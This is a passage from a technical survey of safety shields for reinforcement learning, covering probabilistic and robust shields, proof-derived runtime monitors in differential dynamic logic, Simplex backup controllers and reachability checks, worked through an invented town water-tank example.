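| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0% (77.1%) | 47.9% (all) | 5.0% (84.8%) |
| Smaller drone grid, 20% | 24.0% | 0% (20.7%) | 24.0% (all) | 20.0% (65.6%) |
| Larger drone grid, 20% | 91.2% | 0% (16.0%) | 13.9% (91.5%) | 20.0% (74.3%) |

In the first two rows, the per-step shield did nothing. In the third, it was both safer and more permissive than the new shield, but nothing guaranteed that in advance. The version that learns during training allowed only slightly fewer choices in most cases. Even for the larger drone grid, with about 87,000 states, it answered some 900 queries per second, and none of the shields needed more than 500 MB of extra memory.

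All of this requires a finite MDP whose probabilities are fully known. For a pump, knowing the probabilities may be harder than making the model finite.

### A violation budget for uncertain probabilities

Failure rates are usually estimated from data, so they are known only to within a range. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses robust MDPs, which attach a set of possible probabilities to each state and action. The agent chooses actions, and an imagined adversary picks the worst probabilities from the sets.

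Their shield keeps a violation budget y in memory, the probability of a violation that the agent may still incur. It starts at the permitted total p. With each action the agent also assigns a new budget v(s′) to every possible next state. That budget may not be smaller than β(s′), an upper bound on the risk that remains from s′ even if the agent plays safe and the adversary does its worst. For an unsafe state, β is 1. The shield accepts the proposal if

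max Σ P(s′) · v(s′) ≤ y,

where the maximum runs over all the probabilities that the adversary may choose. If the agent randomizes between actions, the shield averages the left-hand side over them.

For the tank with p = 0.05 and a known failure rate of 1 per cent, choosing inflow 2 with cap 2 leads with probability 0.01 to a state that needs a budget of 1. That leaves a budget of (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.99, or about 0.0404, for the case where the pump works. If the agent repeats this choice every hour and the pump keeps working, the budget falls to 0.0307 after the second hour and 0.001 after the fifth. This is too little to choose the pair with certainty in the sixth hour, but the agent could still choose it with a probability of about 10 per cent and play safe otherwise.

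Suppose the failure rate is estimated from ten failures in 1,000 hours. The 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. The shield has to use the upper bound, so the budget lasts two hours instead of five.

Four theorems give the shield's guarantees. By the first, if β at the start is at most p, every policy that obeys the shield has a violation probability of at most p for any probabilities in the sets, and an agent that has obeyed the shield so far can always continue to obey it. By the second, the shield loses little, if any, reward compared with the best safe policy, and none if β is exact. If the shield uses only a simplified state, the second theorem also requires that the history of simplified states determine the history of full ones. The other two theorems extend both results to an MDP with unknown probabilities,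 as long as the learned sets contain the true values. The guarantees then hold with the same confidence as the intervals.

This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the agent has to declare in advance how it divides the budget among the possible next states. The declaration gives the shield information about other branches that it cannot get from the run itself.

Rare failures are hard to rule out because a record without failures does not prove they are impossible. The method therefore needs either a list of all possible transitions or a known minimum probability for each one. If that minimum is 1 in 10,000, ruling out an unseen failure for a single state and action at the same confidence level takes about 37,000 samples without a failure. Collecting that many from a pump observed once an hour takes more than four years.

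The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming buffer, a grid with bombs and a Pacman game. The Pacman shield left out the coins, which don't affect safety, so it covered only 4,624 states. The researchers drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action from a simulator, set the overall confidence to 95 per cent and trained with three random seeds. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever they existed. With few samples, the sets were too wide for any shield to meet the requirement, for example in the slippery version of Pacman. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned more reward but frequently broke the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes.

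Each safety measurement uses only 15 episodes. Observing no violations in 15 episodes is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 18 per cent, so for Pacman's 5 per cent limit, the theorem is much better evidence than the measurements.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents an earlier form of this method for known probabilities. *ProSh* (2025) uses a similar budget when the model is unknown, but its budget limits an expected discounted cost, in which later violations count for less, and the properties it enforces hold only approximately. Researchers are still working on how to learn the model, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026).

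A budget suits a task that ends, such as a delivery flight. The tank has to run for years, and an agent that uses up its budget in the first five hours must take only safe actions from then on. The operator could renew the budget every day, but at 5 per cent a day the probability of at least one violation in a month can reach 79 per cent. Risk still accumulates across renewals, so p has to be small enough for the number of renewals.

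### Safe sets for continuous states

Neither of these methods can compute a shield directly on a continuous water level. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, can, at the price of a strong assumption about its structure. In a linear MDP, the probability of landing in a region A from state x with action u has the form

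P(A | x, u) = φ₁(x, u) · ν₁(A) + … + φ_d(x, u) · ν_d(A).

The engineer must know the d features φ, and these features must not change too abruptly with x. The measures ν are unknown. The number of actions is finite.

The aim is to find a set of states that the agent can stay inside for N steps, starting anywhere in it, with probability at least 1 − ε. Hashimoto and colleagues use the same backward recursion as before, but estimate each expected value by regression on observed transitions and then subtract a margin that is large where data are scarce. They first prove that, for a candidate set fixed in advance, with probability at least η, every state the estimate accepts meets the requirement for that set. The proof needs an independent batch of data for each step of the recursion. A second theorem covers a version that replaces the continuous states with a grid and subtracts another margin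 for the rounding error.

The search for a good set also uses data, and the chosen set may have looked safe in that sample only by luck. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore certify the set on data not used in the search. They also warn of the same accumulation problem when N is greater than 1: an agent that freely combines actions from the safe lists of successive steps may lose the N-step guarantee.

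They tested the method on a version of MountainCar, where an underpowered car must build up momentum to climb a hill. They used 108 features and a grid of 200 positions by 30 velocities. Without a shield, 9 of 30 training runs stayed within the limits throughout. With the shield, all 30 did, for both learning algorithms they tried. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with the shield for one algorithm and fell from 23 to 20 for the other.

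The result is encouraging, but it does not test the theorem. The car's motion is deterministic, so the experiment provides no evidence about random failures. The car also cannot satisfy the linear assumption exactly, because it can land on infinitely many different points, and no mixture of 108 fixed measures can produce a separate point mass for each of them. Hashimoto and colleagues present the assumption as a compromise that keeps the problem tractable, and don't claim that physical machines satisfy it.

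### What a hybrid system adds

These papers are only partial counterexamples to the claim if it is read as being about hybrid systems. They give guarantees under random failures, but their models contain no differential equations. In TempestPy, the user has to divide continuous values into cells, and the tool stores every state explicitly, which limits it to small models. Its automatic translation into PRISM covers the authors' own grid worlds, but for a tank, an engineer would have to write the model by hand and justify the cells.

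A second obstacle is that a real pump can stop at any moment, not just on the hour. At 2.5 m with inflow 2 and cap 2, the level stays constant until the pump stops, then falls by 2 m per hour. It therefore drops below 1 m before the next decision only if the pump stops in the first 15 minutes. If the pump is equally likely to stop at any time, the risk for that hour is about 0.25 per cent, a quarter of what the shield computes. Here the shield overestimates the risk, but hourly checks can also miss a violation, as in the game.

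In an MDP, the probability of the next state may depend only on the current state and action, so a constant failure probability of 1 per cent per hour is easy to express. But if a pump wears out, the state must include its age, and if a repair's chance of finishing depends on how long it has already taken, the state must include that time too. Counting the hours since the pump's last service, for up to a year, turns the tank's seven levels into about 61,000 states, which is manageable. Adding a second pump with its own service date raises the number to more than 500 million.

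## Monitors derived from proofs about differential equations

Games and Markov decision processes both put the tank's level on a grid and sample it once an hour. An engineer can instead prove a statement about the differential equation, treating the level as a real number and time as continuous. The proof is finite even though the system has infinitely many states, and a computer can check every step.

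### The tank as a hybrid program

The logic behind the monitors in this section is differential dynamic logic (dL), which André Platzer introduced in the late 2000s. It describes a hybrid system as a hybrid program, a short program in which some statements are differential equations. The invented town tank looks like this:

```
ctrl:   i := *;  s := *;  ?(0 ≤ i ≤ 2  ∧  0 ≤ s ≤ 2  ∧  h − s ≥ 1)
pump:   p := i  ∪  p := 0
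plant:  t := 0;  { p − s ≤ h′ ≤ p,  t′ = 1  &  t ≤ 1 }
```

In the first line, the controller picks any real numbers for the inflow i and the supply cap s. The question mark introduces a test, and any run that fails it is discarded. In the second line, ∪ is a nondeterministic choice that sets the actual inflow p to either the requested inflow i or zero. The third line starts a clock and lets the level h change for up to an hour, at a rate anywhere from p − s (full demand) to p (no demand).

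The safety claim is one formula:

h ≥ 1 → [(ctrl; pump; plant)∗] h ≥ 1.

The star repeats the program any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every run". So the formula means that if the level starts at 1 m or more, it is still at least 1 m after every run. The plant may stop at any time within the hour, so the formula also covers every moment between two decisions. A dip below 1 m between hourly checks, which the game could miss, would make the formula false.

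The proof needs an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, implies safety and stays true after each pass through the loop. Here h ≥ 1 works, and the first two requirements are trivial. The third follows from the inequality h ≥ h₀ − s·t, where h₀ is the level at the start of the hour. At t = 0 both sides equal h₀. After that, the left side changes at a rate of at least p − s, which is no less than −s because p is never negative, and the right side changes at exactly −s. The inequality therefore holds throughout the hour. Since t is at most 1 and the controller has tested that h₀ − s ≥ 1, the level never drops below 1 m. By induction, this is true for any number of hours.

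Runs that fail a test don't count under this definition of safety, so a controller whose test can never pass would count as safe because it has no runs. The engineer must therefore also prove that some action always passes. In this program, a cap of zero is such an action, because it passes whenever h ≥ 1.

At 2.5 m, the resulting shield permits the same 12 pairs as the game did, but it also works between grid points. At 2.37 m, it permits any cap up to 1.37, whereas a half-metre grid would round the level down to 2 m and permit a cap of at most 1.

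If the town must always be able to draw 0.5 m/h, no invariant exists, for the same reason that the game had no winning region. Limiting outages to three hours helps here too. Let c be the number of failed hours since the pump last worked. At the start of each hour, the invariant is

h ≥ 2.5 − 0.5c,

and this single inequality describes all 22 winning states of the game. The proof also works with letters instead of numbers. If r is the full inflow, q the minimum supply and n the longest outage in hours, one working hour must refill what n failed hours drained. This requires r ≥ (n + 1)·q, in a tank tall enough to hold the reserve. With r = 2 and q = 0.5, n can be at most 3. The game had to be solved again to show that four-hour outages are too long, whereas the symbolic proof gives the limit for every tank of this kind.

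### From the proof to a monitor

The proof covers any controller, including a neural network, as long as something checks that it takes only permitted actions. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) showed how to derive that check automatically with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL. Every proof step in KeYmaera X must go through a small core of axioms, so errors in the rest of the software can't produce a false proof.

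ModelPlex starts from a second kind of formula, ⟨program⟩P, which means that at least one run of the program makes P true. Here P states that the variables have their newly observed values, so the formula is true exactly when some run of the program produces the observed change. Evaluating it directly would mean searching through choices and solving differential equations while the machine runs, so the prover does this work beforehand. It turns each test into a condition, each choice into an "or" and each solvable differential equation into its solution. The prover then drops the conditions that are always true. The rest depend on the actual values and form the monitor, which contains only arithmetic and takes a number of operations proportional to its length to evaluate.

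Mitsch and Platzer's running example is also a water tank, though theirs must not overflow. For the town tank, the controller monitor checks that the chosen action is one the proof allowed:

0 ≤ i ≤ 2, 0 ≤ s ≤ 2 and s ≤ h − 1.

After a time t of at most one hour, the model monitor checks that the new level h⁺ is possible under the physical model. It accepts levels between h + (i − s)·t and h + i·t, the range if the pump worked, and levels between h − s·t and h, the range if the pump failed. The monitor needs to cover only constant demand, because any level reached under fluctuating demand could also have been reached under some constant demand. If the tank started at a safe level and the full monitor, which also checks the action, has been true at every step, the current level is safe.

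A model monitor that evaluates to false doesn't always mean danger. The program above leaves out the top of the tank. If the level is 3.5 m, the inflow 2 and the cap 0.5, the program predicts either a rise of 1.5 to 2 m or, with a failed pump, a fall of up to 0.5 m. The real tank rises by 0.5 m and overflows. The monitor raises an alarm, although the overflow is harmless to the town's supply. Mitsch and Platzer take frequent alarms as a sign that the model needs revising.

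An alarm can also come too late. If the tank has the unmodelled leak described earlier, at a rate of 0.1 m/h, the level can fall from 2.5 m to 0.9 m before the model monitor raises an alarm. In hours with lower demand it may not raise one at all, because it can't distinguish a small leak from higher demand. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which assumes a limit on how far the real physics can deviate from the model. With a limit of 0.1 m/h, it would allow a cap of only 1.4 at 2.5 m, instead of 1.5. This keeps the level safe for the next hour. But if the level is already at 1 m, and the pump stays broken and the tank keeps leaking, the fail-safe action doesn't help, because the level will fall even with a cap of zero.

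*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) distinguishes ModelPlex monitors from those in the Simplex architecture because ModelPlex monitors come with a proof of correctness and check the whole model, including the physics. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs to the executable program on a robot, so the main thing left to check at runtime is whether the physical model matches the real system.

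If the engineer knows the gauge's maximum error, the controller can subtract it from each reading. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the monitors to systems whose full state the sensors can't observe. The original safety proof takes much more work for some systems than for others. Mitsch and Platzer count 38 proof steps for their water tank and 3,350 for a robot that must avoid collisions.

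### When the model stops fitting

ModelPlex switches to a fail-safe action as soon as a monitor fails. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) presents a method, justified speculative control, that instead lets a learning agent choose any action when the model monitor fails. Before the agent chooses, the algorithm applies this monitor to the previous state, the action taken and the current state. If the change fits the model, the agent may choose only among actions that pass the controller monitor.

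Their reason is that the proof showed the permitted actions were safe only in the model, which the latest observation has contradicted. The agent may need an action outside the permitted set to get back to familiar conditions. This argument is weak in the tank example. If the monitor has just detected a leak, a cap of zero is still the best protection, but the algorithm no longer enforces it.

The theorem behind the method assumes that the model is accurate, meaning that the environment responds to every permitted action in a way the plant allows. Under that assumption, every state the agent reaches is safe, both during and after training. Within a single run, the guarantee holds as long as the model monitor has been true at every step. When the monitor first fails, the guarantee no longer covers the current state, which may already be unsafe, or any later state.

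The guarantee doesn't automatically return when the physics fits the model again, because the induction must start from a level of at least 1 m and the level may now be 0.8 m. A separate check that h ≥ 1 could restart the induction. At 0.8 m no cap passes the controller monitor, and in Fulton and Platzer's formal definition a run ends when no permitted action is left. An operator would still have to decide what the pump should do.

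They tested the method on a simulated car that must follow another car without hitting it. After 100,000 training steps, they ran each agent from 12,848 starting states:

| Agent | Crashed | Lost the car ahead | Followed it steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without them | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The monitors prevented all crashes, but the agent usually stayed safe by falling too far behind. Fulton and Platzer used a simple learning algorithm on a coarse grid of states, which may explain much of the poor driving.

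In another experiment, Fulton and Platzer injected random faults that moved the two cars two units closer together, with a probability of 5 per cent. After the same amount of training, the agent with the monitors crashed from 5 starting states and the other agent from 10,561. This evidence about random failures in a hybrid system is only experimental, because the theorem doesn't apply when faults make the model inaccurate. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the agent for returning to states that fit the model. At their highest fault setting, 50 per cent, there were 34 crashing states with the reward and 41 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

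A follow-up, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), gives the agent a finite list of plausible models, and the agent removes those that its observations contradict. A finite list is awkward when the unknown is a continuous quantity, such as the strength of a worn pump.

### One proof for many possible pumps

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove safety for all values of an unknown quantity at once and let the shield learn the value during operation. For a tank version, suppose the pump never fails, but wear has reduced its full inflow to an unknown constant r between 1 and 2 m/h. The agent always runs the pump at full power and picks only the cap s.

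The shield uses a lower bound b on r and permits a cap s if h + b − s ≥ 1. At a level h of 1 m, the initial bound b = 1 limits the cap to 1. If measurements later show that r is at least 1.6, the shield permits a cap of 1.6 without a new proof, because the proof treats b as a symbolic parameter.

The engineer writes the program, the invariant, the unknowns and the rules for learning about them in a small specification language. A compiler turns this specification into a shield and a list of formulas to prove in KeYmaera X. Some formulas cover the usual requirements on the invariant. Another ensures that a tighter bound never turns a safe state into an unsafe one, and others ensure that each learning rule is correct.

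The unknown can also be a function. In the main example, a train must stop before a given point on a track of unknown slope. Its speed follows v′ = a + f(x), where a is the chosen acceleration and f(x) is the effect of the slope at position x. The engineer must know an upper limit F for f and a limit k on how fast f can change per metre. In one test, the train travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², with F = 3 m/s² and k = 0.0025 per second squared. A fixed shield must allow for the worst slope, where the train slows at only 4 − 3 = 1 m/s², so it must reserve 30²/(2 × 1) = 450 m for stopping.

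Now suppose a measurement shows that f is at most 0 at the train's current position. Over the next 450 m, f can rise to at most 0.0025 · 450 = 1.125. The brakes therefore achieve a deceleration of at least 2.875 m/s², and the train can stop within about 157 m. The shield can let it accelerate for much longer. As the train moves on, the shield loosens the bound on f at the rate k·v until a new measurement tightens it.

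### How statistics enter the guarantee

Measurements contain noise, so a learned bound may be wrong. Suppose the tank's flow meter has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/h, and 25 readings average 1.8 m/h. If the probability of a wrong bound may be at most one in a million, the shield must subtract 4.75 standard errors:

b = 1.8 − 4.75 · 0.2/√25 ≈ 1.61.

A single reading of 1.8 would give 0.85, which is worse than the bound of 1 the engineer started with. If the permitted probability were one in a thousand, the same reading would give 1.18. A shield can therefore get a tighter bound by collecting more readings or accepting more risk. On the train, though, older readings come from further away, where the slope may be different, so averaging more of them doesn't always help.

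The engineer sets a total safety budget ε, for instance 10⁻⁶, and the shield deducts the risk of each new statistical bound from it. By the main theorem, a run stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε. Once the budget is used up, the shield keeps its last bounds that hold everywhere and stops taking statistical risks. Running longer adds no risk, because the risk comes from learning, whereas the risk of the per-step probabilistic shields in the previous section grew with every hour of operation. However, an agent that starts afresh in a new environment needs a new budget, which adds to the total risk.

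The agent can learn when to spend the budget and which readings to combine, but it must make these choices without seeing the readings. Otherwise it could take 20 measurements and keep the most favourable one. The shield never uses a reading in more than one control cycle. The agent's position in later cycles depends partly on earlier readings, so reusing them would reintroduce the same bias. The calculation also requires independent errors. Twenty-five readings from a meter that always reads 0.3 m/h too high would give a bound that looks reliable but might be wrong.

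### Four case studies

Feng and colleagues compared the adaptive shield with no shield and with a fixed shield in the style of justified speculative control. To make the comparison fair, they gave the other two agents the learned bounds as information. The results are averages over three training runs, and a higher score is better.

| Task | Score without a shield | Score with a fixed shield | Score with an adaptive shield | Training crashes without a shield |
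|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one fixed hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train, changing slopes, precise sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train, gentle slopes, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither kind of shielded agent crashed in training or testing. The fixed-hill task used 80,000 training steps and a total budget of 10⁻³, while the other tasks used 400,000 steps and a budget of 10⁻⁷ per episode. Shielding took about 2 to 14 per cent of training time.

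On the fixed hill, the choice of statistical method greatly affected the score. The noise there is uniform, and Feng and colleagues estimated its effect with Hoeffding's inequality, which relies on each error being bounded. When they used the weaker Chebyshev inequality instead, the bounds were so loose that the score fell to 5.4, no better than with a fixed shield.

With changing slopes and a precise sensor, an agent that used readings at every step scored 9.6, and one that combined them every 20 steps scored 8.5. With gentle slopes and a noisy sensor, the first scored 6.4 and the second 8.7. The agent that learned its own schedule scored 9.1 in both cases, slightly below the best fixed schedule in the first case and above it in the second.

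In the river task, a robot must gather information to find a bridge at night, using a lamp that consumes energy and works only within 5 m. Under the fixed shield, the robot could never determine the bridge's position with enough certainty to cross. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and move along the bank until it found the bridge.

In the aircraft task, the unknown is whether the intruder follows the rules for avoiding collisions. There are two independent pieces of evidence, and each wrongly indicates a rule-following intruder once in 10,000 cases. One piece is not enough to meet an error budget of 10⁻⁷, but the probability that both are wrong is 10⁻⁸. If both indicate that the intruder follows the rules, the aircraft can make a gentler manoeuvre.

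A budget of 10⁻⁷ is too small for these experiments to test the bound, since there would probably have been no crashes even if the true risk were 100 times the bound. A more informative experiment used larger budgets, and the crash rate stayed below the bound and fell with it. For the train with the noisy sensor, a budget of 0.1 per episode led to an average of 124 crashes over at least 4,000 episodes, where the bound was at least 400. With a budget of 0.001, the average was 0.3 and the bound was at least 4.

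### Rare failures remain worst cases

An engineer can handle a pump failure in two ways. One is to include it in the program as a nondeterministic choice, which treats it as a worst case, as in a game. The other is to leave it out, as Mitsch and Platzer do with a failed valve, and rely on the model monitor to detect it, in which case the original guarantee holds only until the first failure. Neither method can take into account that failures are rare.

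Feng and colleagues add probabilities to the guarantee, but these describe errors in what the shield has learned. Their theorem requires the plant model to allow every change that has a positive probability, so a pump that fails in 1 per cent of hours must appear in the program as one that could fail at any time. Random terms may appear only in measurements. The method therefore covers a sensor that gives false readings at a known rate, but its guarantee is no stronger when pump breakdowns are rare. An engineer could model gradual wear as an unknown function of time that declines at a limited rate, but a sudden stop would exceed any such limit.

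For a simple system, an engineer can add the missing probability by hand. The proof for outages of up to three hours fails only if the pump is out for four hours in a row. If the pump fails in each hour independently with probability 0.01, the probability that it fails in all four of any given hours is 10⁻⁸. A year has 8,760 hours in which such a run could begin, so the probability of a violation in a year is at most about 0.00009. The shield still has to keep the full three-hour reserve, and the calculation depends on the assumption of independence. A real pump that breaks down usually stays broken until someone repairs it, which makes long outages far more likely. None of the dL methods described here does this calculation, so they don't refute the claim of Blohm, Herber and Remke, on the hybrid reading.

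Simulink models also remain hard to cover, because an engineer has to write the hybrid program by hand and find an invariant. Feng and colleagues report that 27 of the 32 formulas in their case studies needed little or no human guidance, and that an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour. Few control engineers have that experience. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that methods of this kind also need handcrafted variables such as positions and speeds, whereas many agents learn from camera images.

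Herber has worked on translating Simulink diagrams into dL automatically. If the hybrid program is written by hand, the model monitor can partially check it against the diagram. The monitor is plain arithmetic on old and new values, so an engineer could build it from ordinary Simulink blocks and run it alongside the simulation. If any simulated hour fails the monitor, the two models disagree, but passing every simulated hour doesn't prove that they agree on behavior that wasn't simulated.

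## Backup controllers and reachability checks during operation

A monitor that rejects an action needs a safe one to replace it. In the Simplex architecture, engineers start with a backup controller that supplies this action and work out the states from which it can keep the machine safe. The learned controller may then take any action that leaves the machine in one of those states.

### Deriving the test from the backup

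*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calls this set of states the recoverable region. It is the largest set of safe states that the machine never leaves while the backup is in control. A rover whose backup brakes at full power needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop from speed v, where a is the maximum deceleration. A state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is further away than that.

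For the invented town tank, let the backup close the supply. The level can't fall while the valve is shut, so every level from 1 m upwards is recoverable. Let Δ be the time until the decision module's next check. In the worst case the pump is out and the town draws its full cap s, which lowers the level by s·Δ. The module must therefore switch if

h − s·Δ < 1.

With one check per hour, this is the test that the game and the proof produced, and it rejects a cap of 2 at 2.5 m. But the module can check more often than the agent's hourly schedule. If it checks every minute, the level can fall by at most 0.033 m between checks, so the agent can keep a cap of 2 until the level is down to about 1.03 m. If the pump fails at 2.5 m and the town draws as much as the cap allows, the module closes the valve after 44 minutes, one minute before the level would have dropped below 1 m. The agent can then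 use nearly the whole tank, although a town might prefer early rationing to a sudden cut.

A slow valve needs a larger margin. If it takes three minutes to close and lets the full flow through until then, the module must switch at about 1.13 m.

In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) generated the backup automatically by searching for a simple program that imitates the neural network and that a solver can prove safe. For a pendulum that must stay within 90° of upright, the search found the control action −12.05η − 5.87ω, where η is the angle and ω the angular velocity. The proof supplies a function E that is at most 0 in every starting state, is positive in every unsafe state and never increases while the backup is in control. The states with E ≤ 0 are therefore recoverable. In simulation, the network never took the pendulum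 out of these states, so the backup never had to act. Across the systems they tested, the check typically added a few per cent to the running time.

### Controllers that have to switch together

Many machines have several controllers, and whether one controller's backup works may depend on what another controller does. Phan and colleagues addressed this in a 2017 paper, using a simulated rover with a mission planner that picks the next target and a navigation controller that steers towards it. The rover's battery must never run out, so when the charge is low, the planner's backup sends the rover back to the last charging station it passed. This is safe only if the rover can get there on a known amount of energy, which the ordinary navigation controller doesn't guarantee. Navigation must therefore switch to its own backup whenever the planner does.

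Each component has a contract that states what it assumes and what it guarantees. If the planner keeps the battery charged provided the return trip stays within budget, and navigation guarantees that it will, then together they keep the battery charged. Engineers can then check one component at a time. A central decision module for ten pairs of controllers would have to handle 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

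The rover turns back when its charge B satisfies

B ≤ E_step + E_turn + E_undo + (1 + ε)·E_out.

Here E_step is the most energy one planning period can use, E_turn is the energy needed to turn around, and E_undo is the energy needed to retrace that period. E_out is the energy spent since the last station, and ε is a margin for errors on the way back. In the simulation the first three terms add up to about 5.6 units, the battery holds 100, and ε is zero. The rover turned back with 29.07 units left and reached the station with 0.07. If the return trip had used 0.3 per cent more energy, the rover would have run out of power.

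The proof also assumes that the rover can stop instantly and that obstacles don't move, and it contains no probabilities.

### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the learned controller stayed off until someone switched it on again. *Neural Simplex Architecture* adds an automatic return, which needs a stricter test than the switch to the backup. If the tank's supply reopened as soon as the level rose above 1.03 m, the valve could open and close every few minutes. To prevent this, Phan and colleagues propose either waiting until the machine is well inside the recoverable region, or simulating the learned controller for some steps and returning control only if it would not trigger another switch. For machines with random behavior, they suggest that a probabilistic model checker could replace the simulation, but warn that this may take too much computation.

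They also retrain the network while the backup is in control. The network keeps proposing actions, a simulator works out where each would have led, and the network receives a large penalty for every unrecoverable proposal. On a simulated rover in a field of obstacles, the backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave about 71,000 updates. The researchers tested the network without a backup from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs and reached its target in 865. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs and reached its target in 970. Another 3 million samples of ordinary training helped less. The obstacles stood in the same places during training and testing, so these figures don't show how well the network would do with a different layout.

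Their second example, an artificial pancreas, closely resembles the tank. It delivers insulin to a patient with diabetes and can't take back an excessive dose, so the backup's safest action is to turn the insulin pump off. The researchers deliberately stopped the initial training early. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Their recoverable region protects only against low blood sugar. With the pump off, blood sugar can still rise too high, just as closing the valve protects the tank's level but leaves the town without water.

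### Calculating where the machine could go

The tank's test fits on one line because the level changes at a simple rate. For a drone, a computer has to calculate the reachable states during operation. It usually can't calculate them exactly, so it produces an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps some others. If this set contains no unsafe state, the machine is safe. Otherwise the machine may still be safe, but the module has to switch to the backup controller anyway.

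A common shape for such sets is the zonotope, which consists of all points

c + β₁g₁ + … + βₘgₘ, with every βᵢ between −1 and 1.

The point c is the centre, and each vector gᵢ, called a generator, represents one source of uncertainty. Suppose the tank's gauge reads 2.5 m with an error of up to 0.05 m, and the agent picks inflow 2 and cap 1. Over the next hour the pump adds between 0 and 2 m and the town draws between 0 and 1 m. Ignoring overflow, the new level has centre 2.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 3 and generators 0.05, 1 and 0.5. The level therefore lies between 1.45 and 4.55 m, so the action is safe. The set contains 3 m, although a pump that either works or fails for the whole hour can't produce that level. The extra states don't change the result here, but in other cases they cause needless switches.

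With several variables, a zonotope also records how they are linked. If a pump moves an uncertain amount of water between two tanks, the generator (1, −1) expresses that one tank gains what the other loses. Checking a linear limit a·x ≤ q takes one calculation:

a·c + |a·g₁| + … + |a·gₘ| ≤ q.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) uses this test in its experiments. Non-linear equations require short time steps and an allowance for error at each step. An older approach, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, can handle sets of any shape, but it becomes impractical with more than about four variables.

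Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, ran a reachability check every 0.2 seconds on a simulated wheeled robot whose neural network was trained without obstacles. If the predicted positions overlapped an obstacle, the robot switched to a backup that steers around it, then switched back once the network's predicted path was clear. This takes more computation than a Simplex test because it must propagate sets of states through the network. Extending the prediction from 10 steps to 30 raised the backup's share of the driving time from 27 to 32 per cent and lengthened the trip from 78 seconds to about 89. The longer prediction made the robot react earlier, but it also made the predicted sets larger and the checks less frequent.

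Two parts of this design would need more work before it could guarantee safety. Yang and colleagues accept a setting if its calculations take less than 0.2 seconds on average, so a single calculation could still finish late. They also assume that the backup controller can get around the obstacle from wherever it takes over, but a Simplex proof has to establish this.

A check that looks only one step ahead may block an action too late, since a car can be going too fast to stop well before it reaches the obstacle. Simplex deals with this through the recoverable region, which can be very hard to calculate. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) avoids calculating it in full by repairing the controller before deployment. The program follows the reachable states forward until it finds a violation, then goes back one step at a time and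 looks for an earlier action it can change to prevent the violation. It repaired unsafe controllers for cruise control, docking and driving. A controller that passes the final check needs no backup for the behavior the model covers, so there is no switch that could fail. The method works only for controllers that divide the states into finitely many cells with one action each, and the search can end without an answer.

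### Masking, replacement and projection

Switching to the backup is a drastic correction when the agent's action is only slightly unsafe. Action projection instead picks the safe action closest to the agent's choice. For example, the tank's post-shield lowered the cap from 2 to 1.5. Action replacement substitutes the backup's action or a random safe one. Masking is another name for pre-shielding.

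A projection can use a control barrier function, which is positive inside the safe region and may fall only slowly as it nears zero. For the tank, this function is h − 1, and the rule is s ≤ α(h − 1). With α = 1 per hour, this is the same as the hourly test. Finding such a function is much harder for a complicated machine. Krasowski and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Kochdumper and colleagues that projects actions using reachable sets instead. It guarantees safety for non-linear systems with bounded disturbances, and its tests included a physical F1TENTH car, which is a small model racer.

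Krasowski and colleagues compared the three approaches on an inverted pendulum and on a quadrotor (a four-propeller drone) moving in a vertical plane. All three used the same set of safe states. They trained each version with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds per algorithm. None of the protected agents violated the safety limits, while the unprotected ones still did so occasionally after their performance levelled off. On the quadrotor, replacing actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and intervened least often.

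The result for masking may reflect their implementation more than the idea. With continuous actions, their mask had to be a box with the same centre as the full range of actions. In the tank the cap runs from 0 to 2, so the centre is 1. At 1.8 m the safe caps run only from 0 to 0.8, which excludes 1, so no such box fits. Projection puts the action on the edge of the safe set, which can leave few safe actions at the next step. In the tank, for example, after projection to a cap of 1.5, a single pump failure can leave zero as the only safe cap. Small rounding errors also sometimes left the projection without a solution, so it needed its own fallback.

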